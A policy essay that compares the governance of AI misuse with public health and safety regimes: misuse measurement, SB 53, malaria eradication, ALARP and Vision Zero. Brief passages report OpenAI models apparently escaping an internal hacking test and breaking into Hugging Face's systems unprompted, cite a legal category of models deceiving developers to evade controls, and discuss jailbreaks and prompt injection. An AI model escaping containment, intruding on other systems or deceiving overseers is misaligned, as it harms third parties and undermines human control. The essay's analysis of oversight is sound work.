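The operators' own accounts of their success are no better. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that the Russians used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and people reporting to their bosses have reason to exaggerate. A 5 also doesn't measure what ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI thought that AI made some of the work easier but that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. The Russian centre's human staff produced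 much of its material.

### When bans rise and misuse falls

Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a service in one year and the developer detects 20% of them. The next year only 800 accounts misuse it, but the developer detects 40% of them.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 800 | Down 20% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 40% | Doubled |
| Bans | 200 | 320 | Up 60% |
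| Cases missed | 800 | 480 | Down 40% |

The developer has done well on every count, but a newspaper that saw only the bans would report a 60% rise in misuse. Judging misuse by bans alone can also make a company look better than it is. If true cases had risen to 1,500 and detection had fallen to 10%, bans would have dropped to 150, and the developer could have announced a 25% drop in misuse.

The missing number is the detection rate, because

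true cases = bans / detection rate

Independent auditors could estimate the detection rate by opening test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse, without warning the staff who look for such accounts. If the developer caught 200 of 1,000 test accounts in the first year and 400 of 1,000 in the second, while its bans rose from 200 to 320, the auditors would estimate 1,000 true cases in the first year (200 ÷ 0.2) and 800 in the second (320 ÷ 0.4). Allowing for chance, the ranges would be roughly 890 to 1,140 and 740 to 870, so the auditors could tell that misuse had fallen. With only 100 test accounts each year, the ranges would overlap and they couldn't be sure. Auditors can imitate only the misuse they know about. If real offenders hide better than the auditors do, the detection rate will look too high and the estimate of true cases will be too low.

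Reports from victims allow a similar check. Suppose that banks and the police trace 100 frauds to 100 different accounts on the service, and the developer finds that it had already banned 20 of those accounts. That again suggests a detection rate of 20%. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many people in a city inject drugs by counting the names that appear on both of two separate lists. The method works only if the lists are independent. Clumsy scammers are probably easier for both victims and developers to spot, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

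Victim surveys help measure the gap between the harm that happens and the harm that people report. Each year, researchers ask the same questions of a random sample of the public, including people who never told their bank about a loss. If complaints go up while losses in the survey stay flat, victims have probably become more willing to complain. The samples need to be large. If one adult in 200 lost money to a given type of fraud, a survey of 10,000 people would find about 50 of them. Surveys also miss people who don't yet know they are victims, and few victims can say whether the criminal used AI.

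Finally, a developer can sample its own traffic, as Meta does. Misuse is so rare that a simple random sample wastes nearly all the reviewers' effort. If 1,000 conversations out of ten million involve misuse, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random will find about one. The developer can do better by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily. If its filter marks 100,000 conversations as suspicious and reviewers find 30 cases in a sample of 5,000, each case stands for 20, which makes 600. If they also find two cases in a sample of 50,000 from the 9.9 million unmarked conversations, each stands for 198, which adds about 400 and brings the estimate to about 1,000.

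The total is about right, but finding one more or one fewer case of misuse among the unmarked conversations would change it by nearly 200. The estimate is least certain for the misuse that the filter does not mark. Reviewers would also have read 55,000 conversations, nearly all of them private and innocent. A model could read them first and pass on only the doubtful ones, but its mistakes would then affect the estimate.

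### A small set of measures

Five measures would cover most of what a government or the public needs to know.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of defeating the safeguards on any leading model | Whether dangerous help is getting harder to obtain | How many people try, or misuse that needs no jailbreak |
| Share of test accounts that a developer detects, next to its number of bans | Whether bans rose because detection improved | Detection of methods that the auditors do not know |
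| Share of sampled accounts and conversations that serve misuse, with separate figures for the worst-affected groups | Whether misuse is becoming more common on one service | Misuse that looks innocent or has moved to another service |
| Losses and injuries from official records and victim surveys, both in total and as a rate | Whether people are suffering less harm | How much of the harm AI caused |
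| Share of bans and refusals that were mistakes | How often the controls hit honest users | Whether errors fell because enforcement became more accurate or weaker |

When the measures disagree, losses and injuries should usually count most, as deaths did in ACCORD. But they show up late, and a developer needs to know sooner if a filter has stopped working. Until they do, the developer has to act on detection and exposure, then check later whether the losses followed.

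Every definition of misuse will also need to change eventually, because offenders change what they do. A company that retrains its reviewers could have them label the same conversations under both the old and new rules, then publish both results. Readers could then see how much of a rise in reported misuse came from the new rules.

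## Which institutions should do the work

Someone has to collect these measures every year and act on the results. For HIV among people who inject drugs, health departments, clinics and community groups share that work, and outbreaks have grown quickly where part of it wasn't being done. With AI misuse, developers do most of the work. Recent laws and agreements deal mainly with rare catastrophes, so few people outside the companies have a duty to look for everyday fraud and harassment.

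### How public health divides the work

A chronic problem keeps changing, so an institution has to keep monitoring it, even where things seem to be going well. Funding has to last through quiet years. Many of the people who know most about the problem have broken a rule, and they need somewhere to report what they know without fear of punishment. An institution must also have the power to act on those reports, and whoever evaluates the results should not profit from them.

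People who inject drugs may avoid a government office, but a community group cannot order an investigation. A syringe programme that opened in Miami in 2016 began routine HIV testing in 2018 and found ten new infections among its anonymous clients. According to *Rapid Identification and Investigation of an HIV Risk Network*, the programme and the health department then investigated how the cases were connected. All seven people whose infections were very recent entered care, and treatment suppressed the virus in an average of 70 days.

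Community groups can also reach places that clinics do not. *HIV risk and prevention among clients of a delivery-based harm reduction service* describes Harm Reduction Sisters, which began delivering syringes in person and by post across 13 rural Minnesota counties in 2019. The group added HIV testing two years later.

Even an area with plenty of syringes needs surveillance. Syringe programmes in King County, which includes Seattle, gave out more than 7 million syringes in 2017, and the CDC did not rank the county among the 5% most at risk of an outbreak. Yet *Outbreak of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection Among Heterosexual Persons* reports 14 related HIV infections diagnosed there in 2018, all in a small area.

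### When services are missing or close

Scott County, in rural Indiana, usually had fewer than five new HIV cases a year. State health officials began investigating an outbreak there in January 2015, after 11 confirmed cases. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reported a total of 135 diagnoses by 21 April. Most were linked to syringe sharing by people injecting oxymorphone, a prescription painkiller.

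The county had neither of the services that might have stopped the outbreak early. Indiana law did not allow syringe exchanges, and a Planned Parenthood clinic that offered HIV tests had closed in 2013 after cuts to its public funding. In March 2015 the governor authorised an emergency syringe programme, which helped contain the outbreak, according to *Urgent need to expand syringe services programs in South Carolina and beyond*. Gregg Gonsalves and Forrest Crawford of Yale later used a model to estimate that if officials had responded at the start of 2013, the county would have had at most 56 infections by August 2015 instead of 183. Whatever the exact number, delay clearly leads to more infections when each infected person can infect others.

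In 2021 the county's commissioners voted to close the programme. New cases had become rare by then, which made the programme look less necessary.

The health department in Charleston, West Virginia, suspended its syringe programme in March 2018. Sean Allen and colleagues interviewed local people who injected drugs, and they described more sharing and reuse of syringes and less access to HIV testing after the suspension. *HIV Outbreak During the COVID-19 Pandemic Among Persons Who Inject Drugs* (Hershow, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports that state officials noticed the start of an HIV outbreak among people who inject drugs in the surrounding county in October 2019. The timing is consistent with the closure having done harm, but it does not prove that the closure caused the outbreak. A charity clinic in the city was still supplying syringes, and the interviews had no comparison group.

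An AI company could make a similar mistake by cutting its investigations team after a quiet year. It would then ban fewer accounts, which outsiders might take as good news.

### Who watches for AI misuse

Developers can see conversations on their own services and ban accounts that misuse them. The biosecurity specialist David Stiefel makes the case for this work in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. He is encouraged by how Anthropic handled the misuse described in its September report. But Anthropic also decided how hard to look for misuse and what to publish about it.

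The British and American governments pay for AISI and CAISI, so those two bodies have more independence. But their job is to evaluate and advise, and they do not pursue individual scammers.

Companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers. GIFCT, an industry body that counters terrorism online, set up a group in early 2026 to share signs of emerging threats. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, want AI developers and social media companies to share such signs routinely. They also want a regular way for outside researchers to contribute, partly because small websites that extremists use are unlikely to join a formal scheme.

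The US government has added a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". CGTN (2026) reports that an order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form it with industry. It is meant to find and fix software flaws, which could make hacking harder but would do little about romance scams.

### What companies must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

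- someone dies or suffers an injury because of unauthorised access to a model's parameters;
- someone dies or suffers an injury because the developer lost control of a model;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Victims reported $893 million in AI-linked losses to the FBI for 2025, which would fall below the damage threshold even if a single incident had caused all of them.

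Even a larger fraud might not count, because the law includes cyberattacks and theft only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this excludes crimes that a person directs, whatever their scale. The Cambodian scammers directed every conversation. The law does cover one kind of deliberate misuse, which is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

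The reporting system's first big challenge came in the summer of 2026, although the case was not misuse. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, apparently without anyone telling them to. A state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned about it because the two companies chose to disclose it.

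Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identify a circular requirement in the law. Officials often need details to judge whether an incident shows a higher risk, but a company may have to provide those details only if the incident does show a higher risk. New York and Illinois define critical incidents in the same way. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected events and safety failures before anyone gets hurt, and agencies to have the power to investigate. They would also let companies submit some reports in anonymous, combined form, so that companies don't suffer for finding problems when they look hard for them.

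California keeps individual reports out of its public records system but will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. If the threshold does not change, the summary may contain very little.

The EU AI Act has a lower reporting threshold than California's law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and serious harm to one person's health can qualify. The Act could therefore cover some cases that California's leaves out, but probably not thousands of small frauds. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials may eventually get information about American companies from the EU.

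### Protecting people who report

Employees may know about problems that a company does not report. SB 53 protects any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the law and tells the authorities. It also protects employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update their boards every quarter.

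LawAI finds large gaps in this protection. Contractors and outside evaluators are left out, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour. The labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a "large" developer. An employee can also sue for damages, which may be a stronger deterrent. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection.

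Outside researchers who jailbreak a model to test its safeguards may break the company's terms of service and lose their accounts, just as offenders would. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers who followed agreed rules. A law could make that protection more dependable, since companies could not withdraw it when they disliked a finding.

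California's reporting portal accepts confidential reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But it is for critical safety incidents, so it would not suit a worker in a scam compound who wanted to explain how the operation used AI.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump, committing to internal controls and independent audits. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

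Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

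The published controls mainly concern models that access computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could approve all of these controls without asking how many people use the company's models for fraud.

### Jobs without an owner

| Job | Who does it for AI misuse | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous surveillance | Each developer, on its own service | Someone to combine the figures and follow banned groups between companies |
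| Stable funding | Developers, and governments for AISI and CAISI | Money that a company cannot cut after a quiet year |
| A safe place to report | Companies' internal channels and California's portal | Protection for contractors and outside testers, and a place to report everyday misuse |
| Power to act | Developers ban accounts, and police make arrests | A clear power to make a developer fix weak defences against fraud |
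| Independent evaluation | AISI, CAISI and auditors that companies hire | Someone to check whether bans and warnings reduce victims' losses |

Open-weight models widen the first gap. Banks, phone companies and the police see some of the harm done with downloaded copies, but none of the schemes above makes anyone responsible for combining their information.

### Should voluntary standards come first?

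In *AI Governance* (2024), the lawyer Cason Schmit and several co-authors make a public health argument for voluntary standards. Harm reduction means choosing a practical improvement over an ideal solution that may never work. Here the ideal is traditional regulation, which has penalties but changes slowly. A legal definition of AI precise enough to enforce may soon be out of date, and a broad one leaves companies unsure what it covers. Industry standards, which lawyers call "soft law", can change much faster.

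Schmit accepts that soft law is often hard to enforce, and would tie it to ordinary law. For example, a regulator could be more lenient with a company that follows an approved standard, or treat the company as having met a legal requirement. Similarly, American governments already use the standards of the Joint Commission, a private accreditation body, to help regulate hospitals.

SB 53 gives some support to the worry about definitions. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet the compute threshold, and only OpenAI as meeting both the compute and revenue thresholds. California's technology department must review the definitions every year.

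The record of voluntary promises is less encouraging. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that independent experts would carry out part of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller observed that the promises did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House (2023) described the promises as steps to take while it worked on regulation. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Three years after the first promises, the companies agreed to hire auditors, but this deal was also voluntary. Schmit's plan needs legal incentives to follow eventually, and the federal government has not created them.

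British banks are a clearer comparison, since the worst performers improved most after repayment became compulsory. A voluntary scheme has the least effect on the companies that most need to change, because those companies can choose not to join.

California has come closer to what Schmit proposes. Leading developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks, and SB 53 made large developers publish one and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government checks their claims. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). Because of SB 53, OpenAI is accused of breaking the law rather than just a voluntary promise, and it could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

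But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Voluntary standards therefore seem best for technical details that change every few months, such as how to test for a new kind of jailbreak. The duties to report misuse and admit inspectors change more slowly, and a company has the most reason to avoid them when it has something to hide.

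### "Light" cigarettes and responsible gambling

Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes to smokers worried about their health. Tiny holes in the filter let in air, so a machine that took standard puffs measured less tar. But smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no public health benefit from 50 years of changes in cigarette design. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had known light cigarettes were no safer and had marketed them in ways that discouraged quitting.

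This is the most serious warning for applying harm reduction to AI. The tobacco companies had a measure that showed improvement and a product that seemed to offer smokers a compromise, and both helped them keep selling cigarettes. An AI company could likewise advertise its score on its own jailbreak tests while offenders switched to methods the tests didn't cover.

Gambling companies used the idea of "responsible gambling" to put much of the burden on customers. A British industry campaign told people, "When the fun stops, stop", and early versions printed "fun" in larger letters than the rest. A randomised experiment published by Philip Newall and colleagues in 2022 found no evidence that the message reduced betting. In 2020 a House of Lords committee had reported that 60% of the industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so, which means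 that an effective message would have been very expensive for the companies.

AI developers are in a better position because they presumably earn very little from scammers' subscriptions. But strong checks can annoy honest customers and delay a release. Developers therefore have a financial reason to call a preventable problem inevitable, and the language of chronic disease could help them do so.

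The industry also has political influence. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Experts also move into industry and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they do not show that anyone's advice was biased, but a regulator will struggle to find experts with no ties to the companies.

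### Keeping companies involved but not in charge

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. Governments can keep tobacco companies at a distance partly because scientists can buy cigarettes and test them. Nobody can buy a representative sample of AI misuse, because the evidence is in private conversations on AI companies' computers, and most people would not want a government agency to read them all. AI companies can also ban an account within minutes, while an outside agency would first have to ask for the records.

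Developers therefore have to detect misuse and respond to it first, but they don't have to decide what to count or who checks the results. SB 53 already bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule resembles the American ban on the word "light" on cigarette packets. Extending SB 53's ban to claims about fraud and harassment would make it more useful for managing everyday misuse.

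Auditors need more freedom than they had after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only for an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public still learned a great deal from their report. But a company should not be able to exclude its own mistakes from an audit, and under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor.

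Gambling companies in Britain used to decide how much they gave to research and treatment. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy, and public bodies decide how to spend it. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for auditors chosen by a regulator rather than by the developers, and the funding would continue even after a year without scandals.

Independent testers could start some of this work without the companies' help. For example, they could open accounts and imitate misuse to estimate how much of it a developer catches. They would need legal protection, because the developer could otherwise treat them as real offenders.

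## What targets to set and what to promise the public

A regulator who sends auditors into AI companies has to tell the auditors what counts as good enough, and ministers have to tell the public what to expect. In voice-cloning fraud, for example, a criminal might copy a man's voice from a recording, then use it to call his mother and say he has been arrested and needs bail money. A government could promise to end such calls, decide how many are acceptable, or aim for zero without setting a deadline. Governments have tried all three approaches with older dangers. The malaria campaign of the 1950s shows how much damage a failed promise can do, while Sweden has kept its target of zero road deaths for nearly three decades without meeting it.

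### The promise to eradicate malaria

In the 1940s, the insecticide DDT made it much easier to kill the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Workers had to spray older insecticides on house walls every week, but DDT lasted six months or a year. Early programmes showed that spraying could stop transmission, and that malaria did not always return when the spraying ended. Mosquitoes in Greece began to resist DDT in 1951, which supporters of eradication took as a reason to hurry. The WHO's member states approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955.

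*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes a campaign that allowed little doubt. A UNICEF official called control "a primitive technique" and expected eradication to take four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation. Countries could get international money only if they adopted the WHO's goal and methods. They stopped draining marshes, and research shrank because the planners believed they already knew enough.

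According to *The Global Health System*, the programme succeeded in 25 countries, most of them islands or relatively rich. It left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. The United States had supplied more than 85% of the WHO's special malaria fund, but stopped paying in 1963. Trainers had used Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, as a model, but its surveillance system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration, and a large epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969.

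In 1969 the member states accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should control it instead. But the campaign had spent 14 years telling donors that control was second-rate. UNICEF and other large agencies moved their support to general health programmes, and foreign aid for malaria control averaged less than $20 million a year between 1975 and 1994. Severe epidemics broke out in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s.

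The broken promise was not the only cause, since a recession and expensive oil also made spraying harder to afford. But cuts in control are dangerous whatever the reason, because malaria returns when control stops. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) explain this in *Malaria resurgence*, a review of about 80 years of resurgences. Newman (2012) notes in *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* that the vast majority of them followed a weakening of control programmes, most often for lack of money.

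A promise to eliminate a problem gives funders a reason to stop paying when the effort almost succeeds, as well as when it fails. China's Huai River Basin had almost eliminated malaria by 1987, according to *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination*. One local disease control centre then spent nothing on routine malaria control from 1992 to 2002, and the disease came back across the region from 2003.

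### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but does not promise an end to accidents. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

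This test demands more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a precaution costs C and prevents harm worth B, ordinary analysis recommends it only when C is less than B. Under ALARP a company must adopt it unless

C > k × B

where k is greater than 1. HSE sets no fixed value for k, but allows a larger one when the risk is larger to begin with. Suppose that a bank could prevent £4 million of voice-cloning fraud a year by phoning customers before certain transfers, at a cost of £6 million. Ordinary analysis would reject the calls. If the regulator set k at 3, the bank would have to make them, and would have to spend up to £12 million if necessary.

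Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, and save this detailed calculation for new or very dangerous technology.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) also sets limits for the yearly risk of death. HSE treats a risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable. It normally considers a risk unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if it exceeds one in 1,000 for workers or one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE calls a risk between these limits "tolerable" rather than acceptable, meaning that society will live with it for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under control and keeps checking whether it could be lower.

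The finance writer Patrick McKenzie takes a more permissive view in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, arguing that businesses should accept some fraud. A shop could end card fraud by never trusting a stranger. Requiring a handshake before every sale would stop most foreign gangs, but it would also drive away most customers. Because each check loses some honest buyers, a shop should stop adding checks when the next one would cost more than it saves. A company selling software at a 90% margin can tolerate far more fraud than one selling phones, because a stolen copy costs it almost nothing.

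McKenzie's argument works for shops because they usually bear the loss. In the United States, a defrauded cardholder can reclaim nearly all the money from the bank, which recovers it from the shop. The shop is therefore deciding how much of its own money to risk. McKenzie sees more room for regulation in cases such as identity theft, where companies can "spend other people's risk budgets". Voice cloning is one of these cases, since the mother who pays the false bail has probably never used the software. ALARP suits her case better because it makes companies spend more on prevention than they would if they simply balanced costs against benefits.

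### Sweden's target of zero

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. *This is Vision Zero*, from the Swedish transport administration (Trafikverket), points out that people already expect this of railways and airlines.

Sweden's Vision Zero policy assumes that drivers will always make mistakes, so engineers are expected to build roads where a mistake doesn't kill anyone. Roundabouts tend to have more crashes than traffic lights, but the crashes are slower and kill fewer people. Sweden also rebuilt many rural roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic, which prevents head-on collisions and cuts deaths by around 80%. Drivers still have to obey the law, but the people who design the roads and vehicles are ultimately responsible for safety.

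Sweden has set no date for reaching zero road deaths, but it sets interim targets and tracks safety indicators as well as deaths. According to the ITF, an intergovernmental transport organisation, officials present the results at a conference every year. The current target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, and Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* shows that the 213 deaths in 2024 were too many for Sweden to be on course to meet it.

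Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 203 in 2025, the lowest number since the Second World War, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). The figures have left out suicides since 2010, which accounts for part of the fall. Sweden also had the EU's lowest road death rate in 2025, at 20 per million people, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*.

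It is less clear how much of this was due to Vision Zero. The European Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024) reports that deaths fell by 26% between 2012 and 2021, hardly more than the 25% fall across the EU. Sweden started from a lower rate, where further cuts are probably harder, but the comparison provides no evidence that its target sped up progress in those years. Sweden had only one fewer death in 2025 than in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home.

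The policy may have mainly benefited people in cars. Värnild, Larm and Tillgren (2019) note in *Incidence of seriously injured road users in a Swedish region, 2003–2014* that researchers have asked whether it protects everyone. The number of seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians in one urban region grew between 2003 and 2017, according to *Factors related to the increasing number of seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians*.

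A goal can be worth pursuing even if nobody expects to reach it, though critics call this irrational. The police, for example, aim for zero murders rather than some ideal number, even though they have limited budgets and know that some murders will happen. They treat each compromise as something to improve on. Under Vision Zero, each remaining death is a reason to look at the road again, whereas under McKenzie's approach a shop that has reached its optimal level of fraud can stop trying to reduce it.

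A zero target can do harm if officials pursue it by punishing people. An American school with a "zero tolerance" policy on weapons suspended a ten-year-old girl who found a small knife in her lunchbox and immediately gave it to her teacher. Her mother had packed it to cut an apple. An AI developer could make the same mistake by banning everyone who asks a suspicious question.

### Three announcements about voice cloning

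An official responsible for voice-cloning fraud would act quite differently under each approach. The details in the table are invented.

| | Promise of eradication | As low as reasonably practicable | Vision Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce | Voice-cloning fraud will end within five years | Companies must take every precaution that is not grossly disproportionate | Nobody should lose their savings to a cloned voice, and such losses should halve in five years |
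| Fund | One promising tool, such as a detector on every phone | Inspectors who compare companies with good practice | Investigations of severe losses, and changes to the systems that allowed them |
| Report each year | The share of phones with the detector | The precautions each company took, and its reasons for refusing others | Severe losses against the interim target, and the share of risky payments that banks held |

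The detector might work well at first, but criminals would then adjust their cloned voices to get past it, much as mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. After five years the minister would have broken the promise, and banks might have neglected their other defences.

Vision Zero fits the victim's side of voice-cloning fraud well. A mother who mistakes a cloned voice for her son's has made an ordinary mistake, like a driver who misjudges a bend. Officials following Vision Zero could advise families to agree on a secret password, but they wouldn't rely on it. They would ask the bank to hold a large payment to a new account, and the cloning service to check that the voice's owner had agreed to the copy. They might accept more failed scam calls and small losses if fewer people lost everything, as Sweden accepted more minor crashes at roundabouts.

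Because offenders adapt, officials would have to revise their measures more often than road engineers do, and would probably miss more of their interim targets. They should say so when they announce the targets.

A government can combine the last two approaches by aiming for zero severe losses and using ALARP to test each new precaution. It could then promise the public that it will take specific actions and publish figures every year, which it can do even while criminals keep trying.

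### Does calling misuse chronic excuse it?

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and people can learn to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model, so OpenAI has to find the fix. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least implies that an agent may fall for tricks because people do. OpenAI had also advised users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid giving the agent broad instructions.

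The Decoder's criticism is right about who can repair the model, but it doesn't make OpenAI's forecast wrong. Britain's NCSC, which doesn't sell an AI agent, also doubts that there will be a complete fix. OpenAI was still working on the problem when it made the forecast, which it published with a security update. For that update, it had trained an automated attacker to find new prompt injections and then trained the agent to resist them. The Decoder also puts too much responsibility on the victims of ordinary scams, given that British transfer fraud appears to have fallen once banks had to reimburse victims.

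Sweden gave road designers more responsibility for safety because drivers will always make mistakes. A developer that expects prompt injection to last could likewise limit what its agent does alone and accept liability when an attack succeeds. If it still cannot make the agent safe enough for banking, it should not offer the agent for that use. Calling the problem chronic becomes an excuse when only users have to change their behaviour.

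False promises of security also do damage. Someone who believes an AI agent is immune to attack has less reason to keep it away from their bank account. Such promises can also weaken the defenders. When malaria seemed about to disappear, there was little reason to train new specialists, and research recovered only when the US army needed drugs for its soldiers in Vietnam.

Complacency is a danger even without such a promise, as the low spending on malaria control after 1975 shows. ALARP can also allow complacency, because HSE does not require companies to match a higher standard that a few others have adopted unless it has recognised that standard as good practice. An AI regulator that updated its idea of good practice only every five years would protect the developers with the weakest safeguards from pressure to improve.

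Even if the optimal amount of fraud is above zero, that does not justify the present amount. In *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, from his newsletter Bits about Money, McKenzie attacks people who dismiss fraud in American social programmes, arguing that they give cover to organised criminals. He also suggests, in his introduction to the Complex Systems podcast episode on healthcare fraud, *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*, that fairly routine work could perhaps prevent tens of billions of dollars in losses.

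### Who may call a harm tolerable?

A company that sells voice cloning earns money from it, and honest customers can use it to narrate a book. A person who loses her savings to a scam that uses a cloned voice may get nothing from the technology. If the company decides how much fraud is tolerable, it is deciding how much of her money to risk.

HSE's limits make some allowance for this problem. The limit for people who have a risk imposed on them is ten times stricter than for workers, who at least get wages. HSE also uses different criteria for proposed schools, hospitals and old people's homes near chemical plants, because the people in them are more vulnerable. A national average can hide such groups. In the late 1990s the average risk of dying in a gas accident was about one in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. But some landlords were skipping safety checks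 and putting their tenants in much more danger, so HSE acted anyway. A limit on voice-cloning losses should likewise apply to the worst-affected group.

Elected politicians have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is tolerable. Parliament discussed reports on the risk that industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames, posed to nearby residents. After improvements, ministers judged the risk just tolerable, and HSE later based its limit for accidents with many deaths on that judgement. Any residents who disagreed knew which politicians had made the decision and could vote against them.

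Even an elected government can overlook victims who are few or embarrassed. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* advises decision makers to take explicit steps to find out what worries the public and why. For voice cloning, ministers should consult people who have lost money and show them the companies' figures before setting a limit. Making companies repay victims, as British banks must, might also make the companies less opposed to a stricter limit, but it would not mean that the victims had consented.

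Victims abroad are in the weakest position because they cannot vote in the country that regulates the developer. Many of the people the Cambodian scammers contacted were in the United States, but the next group could target people anywhere. A government that counts only its own residents' losses could call a level of fraud tolerable because most of it falls on foreigners.

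## Misuse too severe to tolerate

Swedish engineers can study a road death and change the road where it happened. Fraud teams and needle exchanges also use past harm to prevent future harm. This method fails when a single case of misuse could kill thousands of people, because the lesson would come only after the disaster. Developers and governments have to prevent even the first case, and people disagree about how much to restrict AI to do so.

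### Learning from attacks that have not happened

Suppose that criminals commit 10,000 frauds a year with AI, each doing 1 unit of harm, and that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that does 1,000,000 units. The frauds and the attack have the same expected harm, 10,000 units a year (10,000 × 1 and 0.01 × 1,000,000).

The frauds are much easier to manage. There are about 27 a day, so if a new filter halves them, investigators can see the drop within a week or two. If the filter doesn't work, they can try another. A team that learned enough from its cases to cut fraud by 10% a year would reduce the yearly harm by almost two-thirds in a decade.

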